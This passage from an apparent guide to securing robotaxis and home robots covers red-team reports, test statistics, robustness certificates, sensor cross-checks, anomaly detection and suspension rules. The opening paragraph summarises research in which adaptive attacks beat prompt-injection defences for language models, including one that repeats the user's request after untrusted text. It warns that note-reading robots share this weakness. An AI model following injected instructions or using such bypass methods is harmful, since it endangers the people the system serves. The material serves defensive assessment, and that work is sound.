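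The results for text are worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences meant to stop language models from following malicious instructions. They bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on task. The maker of a household robot might do the same when the robot reads a note on the fridge. Against this defence, a standard set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1%, but the rate rose above 95% when an automated search adapted the attacks to the defence. More than 500 people also tried to defeat the defences in an online competition, and they succeeded in every scenario. None of these tests involved a robot, but a robot that reads notes with a language model has the same weakness.

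Some defences hold up better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against printed patches that hide people from a camera. Adaptive attacks easily bypassed one called SAC but had little effect on another called PAD. Zheng and colleagues think this is because PAD uses a complex model, which makes it hard to calculate how to improve the patch. That is a weak reason for confidence, since an attacker could use trial and error instead. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car.

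### What a red-team report should state

A red team could report that it "found no successful attacks" after an afternoon of testing or after a year. An assessor needs six facts to tell the difference. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Access | The sign-reading software, the rule for comparing signs with the map, and one taxi; no access to the map itself |
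| Budget | $60,000, including wages |
| Time | Three people for six weeks |
| Attempts | 400 designs in simulation; the 30 most promising printed and tested once each on a track |
| Successes | None on the track, although four designs fooled the camera software and only the map check kept the taxi at 30 |
| Stopping rule | 30 track tests, a number fixed in advance; no earlier campaigns |

The entry on access should also cover what the team knew. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does this concisely for attacks on AI models that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but can't see the model's internal parameters. The attacker may query the defended system for up to 10 rounds, so readers can see that the results don't cover someone who tries 1,000 times.

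The 30 track tests support a weaker claim than they seem to. If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

If a team runs 30 attack trials and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. If every attack used tape, the result doesn't cover attacks that use a projector.

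As with the 60 signs, the trials have to be independent. If a design either always works or never does, testing three designs ten times each amounts to only three trials, and the same calculation would then allow a success rate as high as 63%.

An adaptive search deliberately breaks this assumption, because the team uses each failure to improve the next attempt. It is better for the team to search for as long as its budget allows, freeze its best designs, and then measure how often they work in fresh trials. If the search finds no working attack, the effort spent is still evidence, but the company can't convert 400 failed attempts into a percentage.

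The stopping rule matters because a company could keep testing until it gets the result it wants. If an attack's true success rate is 10%, a campaign of 30 trials has only a 4% chance of recording no successful attacks. But if the company runs ten such campaigns and reports only the best one, there is a 35% chance that the reported campaign will show no successful attacks.

The red team should also get credit for making the taxi stop unnecessarily. If it looked only for crashes, it would miss attacks such as a prankster using a mirror to stop the taxi.

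### Tests on whole vehicles and in simulation

A test on the whole vehicle includes everything between the sign and the brakes, such as the map check and the memory for signs. Most research doesn't test that whole sequence. In *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that studies of attacks on sensors use very different measures of success and rarely establish whether the vehicle does anything dangerous, which a track test can show directly.

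Each test drive covers only one distance, angle and light level at a time. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches in varied conditions and found that attacks became less effective with distance and in brighter light. A sticker that has no effect on a taxi at noon may therefore work at dusk. The defences also ranked differently on the photographs. PAD was among the best three on digital images, but many others did better in the physical tests because PAD tended to mistake people for patches. In a car, that mistake could remove a pedestrian from the camera image.

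Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of light, distance and traffic, including a child on the crossing, but it fails when it leaves out something that matters on the road. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, studied an attacker who uses an infrared projector and a device that injects lidar signals to create the same false object in both sensors. They inserted the false data directly into 400 recorded street scenes, and the perception software accepted the false object in 85.5% of them. This is useful evidence of what happens if the signals arrive, but it doesn't show that anyone can deliver them. Doing so would mean aiming two devices at a moving car and matching their timing to within tens of milliseconds, possibly in bright sunlight.

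The taxi company can use each method to check the other. Before the track tests, it writes down which of the 30 designs the simulator predicts will fool the camera. If the simulator predicted four and the same four fool the camera on the track, the company has some reason to trust its other simulated results, but it doesn't have that reason if 12 designs fool the camera.

### Mathematical certificates

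A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an image below a stated size will alter a model's answer. Unlike a red team, it covers every attack within that size, including ones nobody has thought of. Formally, a classifier f is robust at an image x, up to size ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

Randomised smoothing is one way to get a certificate. Another is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, which means that changing the image by a distance d changes the network's scores by at most L × d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that the gap between the two highest scores then gives the certificate. With distance measured in the same way as for smoothing, it is

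C = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2).

If the scores differ by 0.5 and L is 1, no change smaller than about 0.35 can alter the answer. The calculation takes one pass through the network, so it is fast enough for a car.

These guarantees cover only small changes, though. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) set a record for this type of network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its largest model classified 57.0% of test images correctly, and for 41.2% it was correct with a certificate of at least 36/255, or about 0.14. A change of that size is equivalent to altering one colour value in one pixel by 36 steps out of 255. A second version, trained for larger changes, was correct with a certificate of 1 for 22.4% of images. By the same measure, the strip of tape in the earlier example on randomised smoothing is a change of size 8.

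Better networks won't fully solve this, because a bound on pixel changes is the wrong kind of guarantee for a new object in the scene. A person who hangs up a sign or places a mirror changes thousands of pixels by large amounts. The size of the change also depends on the car's position. Halving the distance makes the tape cover four times as many pixels, which doubles the change. A new object may also change the correct answer. If somebody steps into the road, the car must not keep its previous answer. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

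Patch certificates come closer to the problem, since they let the attacker do anything within a small area. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, describe the usual idea. The software makes many copies of an image, each with a different region masked, and places the masks so that at least one hides the patch completely wherever it is. It then compares the answers. With square images, masks and patches, the number of masks in the simplest arrangement is

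N = ⌈image width / (mask width − patch width)⌉²,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For an image 224 pixels wide, masks of 100 and patches of 32, that is 4² = 16. Their guarantee assumes a single rectangular patch of known size.

The results depend heavily on those assumptions. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on ImageNet. The best one, PatchCURE, certified correct answers for 53.4% of images against one patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the image. Against two patches 48 pixels wide, neither PatchCURE nor another leading method certified any images.

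PatchCURE's certificates also assume that the original image is clean, but a taxi can't check whether the sign in front of it is clean. When Zhou and colleagues gave PatchCURE images that already contained a successful attack, it certified none of them. Their own method certified 24.8% at the larger patch size. That method took 34 hours to process ImageNet's 50,000 validation images on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A car at 80 km/h travels 54 metres in that time.

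A more basic problem with masking is that, on the taped speed sign, the mask that hides the tape also hides the digit underneath, so the software can't recover the 3.

### Defences and their assumptions

A defence works as long as its assumption about the attacker holds, so a safety case should state the assumption beside the defence.

Cross-checking several sensors assumes that one manipulation can't deceive them all in the same way. A road sign altered with tape passes a cross-check between two cameras because both see the tape. This limits defences like the one in *AD²* (2026), which looks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. Different types of sensor give better protection, since a lidar and a camera rarely fail for the same reason. But *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on perception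 and cites one in which specially made objects deceived camera, lidar and radar together. It also finds that few studies examine the software that combines the sensors' data.

Running a second AI model on the same camera adds less protection than it seems to. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xue and Li, 2026) describes patches that were designed against several detection models at once and also worked on models not used in the design. A safety case that counts two models as independent should include tests with such patches.

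A stored map protects the taxi only if the company is careful about how it accepts changes. Towns change speed limits, so the map has to be updated. But if the software updates it after 20 taxis report the same new limit, a strip of tape on one sign can change the map, because all 20 reports come from that sign. A safer rule is to accept a lower limit at once and a higher one only after the town confirms it, although taxis would then drive too slowly for a few hours after a real increase.

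**Consistency over time.** Filtering out brief errors, as tracking does, helps only if false readings flicker. Those caused by tape don't, and those caused by recent attacks on driving models don't flicker much. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches on three systems that drive with the help of a language model, and the errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. *ReasonBreak* (2026) counted an attack as successful if it shifted the vehicle's path by at least half a metre. Requiring the shift to last for five steps instead of one hardly changed the success rate.

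Slow attacks are particularly hard to detect because each step looks normal. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a detector for false satellite signals that gradually shift a car's position. In one continuous recording with only two attacks, the detector responded within four readings of the start of each. However, it also raised alarms during normal driving.

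Relying on anomaly detection means assuming that attacks look more unusual than harmless behaviour. In the drone tests, a defence called VOGUES raised an alarm 3.7% of the time when a person was simply walking, but 66.3% of the time when that person carried an ordinary umbrella. The adaptive pattern triggered an alarm 52.4% of the time, less often than the ordinary umbrella did. Detectors can also miss attacks. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a detector trained to spot adversarial patches flagged only one of 525 photographs of a new pattern.

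Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem for a large fleet. If the taxis read ten million signs a week and the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them, there are 10,000 false alarms a week, or about one a minute. If there are five attacks a year and 20 taxis pass each altered sign, only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. The company can't stop a taxi for every alarm, and staff who see about 5,000 false alarms for each real one will stop looking closely.

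Waiting for a second taxi to report the same sign would reduce random false alarms to about ten a week, if the errors were independent. Errors caused by the sign itself, such as a faded digit, would remain because all the taxis run the same software. Those alarms are still worth checking because a faded sign needs repainting. Waiting for a second report is acceptable only because the taxi keeps to the lower limit in the meantime.

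### Choosing a response

Stopping protects a taxi from a false speed limit, but driving on at the lower of the posted and mapped limits does so with less disruption. Stopping helps an attacker who wants to trap the passengers. The taxi can't detect motives, so its response has to depend on what it can observe, such as a sign that doesn't match the map or people trying the door handles.

| Response | Taxi with passengers | Robot carrying a load |
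|---|---|---|
| Continue cautiously | Best for a suspicious sign; dangerous if the taxi can't tell whether the road is clear | Often necessary for a few seconds, to finish lowering a person or a pan; dangerous if the attack controls the arm |
| Stop | Best when something may be in the way; bad when people are trying to trap the taxi | Fine with an armful of laundry; bad with a resident halfway out of her chair |
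| Leave the area | Best when people threaten the passengers and there is a clear way out | Usually bad until the robot has put its load down |
| Ask a remote operator | Good for confusing scenes; too slow for a decision within a second or two | Good once the load is safe, if the owner allows video from the home |

Some situations call for two or three of these responses in sequence. Suppose a taxi is driving at 50 km/h when its lidar reports an obstacle 40 metres ahead but its camera shows an empty road. The taxi can slow to 20 km/h and keep looking. This cuts its braking distance from about 19 metres to 3, assuming it brakes at 5 metres per second squared and not counting reaction time. If the obstacle is a phantom caused by a mirror, it disappears once the lidar no longer points into the mirror, and the taxi can drive on. If the obstacle is still there at close range, the taxi stops, because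 hitting a real person would be far worse than a delay.

If people surround a stopped robotaxi or try to get in, it should alert an operator and the police, tell the passengers what is happening, and look for a clear way out, including behind it. It should keep the doors locked from outside, but the passengers must be able to open them from inside, since people have set fire to robotaxis. If there is no clear way out, the taxi shouldn't push through the crowd on its own judgement. The passengers then depend on how quickly help arrives, so the company should measure that time in drills and include it in the safety case.

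A remote operator can often recognise a trick that deceives only the software, such as stickers computed to make it misread a stop sign. But the operator sees the street through the taxi's cameras and over a radio link, and an attacker may be able to cover the cameras or jam the link. Operators are also scarce. If 20 taxis ask for help at once, four operators are on duty and each call takes two minutes, the last passengers wait eight minutes for an operator. The taxi therefore needs a safe default for when nobody answers.

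Another difficulty is that the robot's response may depend on the part under attack. If a printed patch is steering the robot's AI model, the maker can't rely on that model to put down a pan of hot oil. A separate controller has to do it, using sensors that the patch doesn't affect, such as a force sensor that detects when the pan is resting on a surface. If the only problem is a suspicious note, the robot can ignore it and finish what the resident asked for. If the robot is lifting the resident, it should lower her back into the chair and then stop, whatever caused the alarm.

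An attacker can deliberately trigger any of these responses, so the company should test each one as if triggering it were the attacker's aim. Slowing down passes this test well, because a prankster who makes taxis drive past a mirror at 20 km/h achieves little.

### Finding and removing a shared cause

The company can calculate how many unexplained stops at one junction should count as a warning of a shared cause. Suppose it serves 5,000 junctions and each has an average of 0.1 unexplained stops a week. If stops happen independently, the chance of three or more at a given junction in one week is about 0.00015, which would produce a false warning somewhere in the network in most weeks. The chance of four or more is about 0.000004, which would produce about one false warning a year, so four is a workable threshold. Busy junctions have more stops than quiet ones, so the company should use a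 separate average for each junction.

Counting events by location finds tape and mirrors left in one place, but not an attacker who moves around. To find a mobile attacker, the company can group events by what the sensors recorded, such as every case in which the lidar data showed a wall that didn't appear in any camera image.

Staff who find an altered sign should photograph it before anyone removes it, because the police may need the evidence and the engineers will want to copy the sign. The company may not be allowed to touch the sign, but it can immediately set the speed limit for that street in its own software or close the street to its taxis. After the highway authority restores the sign, the company should check other streets for the same alteration and test a replica on the track, because the taxis will still misread any other sign taped the same way.

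Other companies also need to know about a suspected attack, because patches that work on one model often work on others, as Xue and Li found, and many brands of lidar share the property that makes them vulnerable to mirrors. Carmakers already exchange cybersecurity reports through the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which they set up in 2015. A useful report on an altered road would give the place, the type of alteration, the sensors it affected and what the vehicle did. The company can leave out the exact pattern until others have had time to test their cars. Any legal duty to report is separate from this exchange and may not cover tape on a sign.

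### When to withdraw a claim or suspend service

The company should decide in advance which findings would make it withdraw a claim, because after an incident, people under pressure to keep the taxis running can usually find a reason to treat it as a special case. The triggers below use the figures from the safety argument for altered speed signs.

| Finding | Claim it undermines | Action |
|---|---|---|
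| The red team finds a sign that the taxi follows on the track | Resist | Withdraw the 5% figure and recalculate |
| That design appears online or on a street | Top claim | Cap speeds at the stored limits, or suspend service on exposed streets, until a fix passes new tests |
| Two drills in a row take more than 30 minutes | Detect | Close a street automatically after the first mismatch until staffing improves |
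| More than 20 taxis pass an altered sign | Recover | Same automatic closure; investigate the delay |
| Somebody has changed a stored limit without permission | Resist and detect | Suspend the whole service until the company has restored and checked the map |
| Signs on more than five streets are altered at once | The company's limit on the attacks it handles | Finish current trips, take no new passengers, call the police |

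The following example shows why the first two rows lead to very different actions. Suppose the company tests a 61st design, which imitates a temporary roadworks sign, and the taxi follows it because the software lets temporary signs override the map. With one success in 61 trials, the upper bound on the success rate rises from about 5% to 7.5%, so the claim to resist is no longer true as written. But the top claim still holds, because the expected number of serious collisions per attack is at most 20 × 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.075, which is below the allowance of 0.1.

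That calculation assumes attackers choose designs much as the testers did. Once somebody posts the working design online, attackers will copy it, and the success rate for those copies could be close to 100%. The expected number of collisions would then be ten times the allowance, as in the insider's attack on the map. The company can tolerate the weakness only while the red team alone knows about it, and only for a short time, because somebody else may find the design independently.

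Repairing the software isn't enough to restore the claim. If engineers train the sign reader to reject the 61st design and then test it only on that design, it will probably pass, but a small variation on the design may still fool it. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke included several that had been trained on known attacks. The company should give the repaired system to a red team that knows what changed, and the team should search for attacks again, with a report as complete as the first.

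The rules for suspension also need limits, because a protester who knows that six altered signs will shut down the service could use tape to alter them. The company can make this harder by suspending service street by street where the evidence allows, and by keeping the exact thresholds confidential. An assessor should still see them, along with the name of the person who can order a suspension. That person shouldn't be the one responsible for the number of trips the taxis complete.
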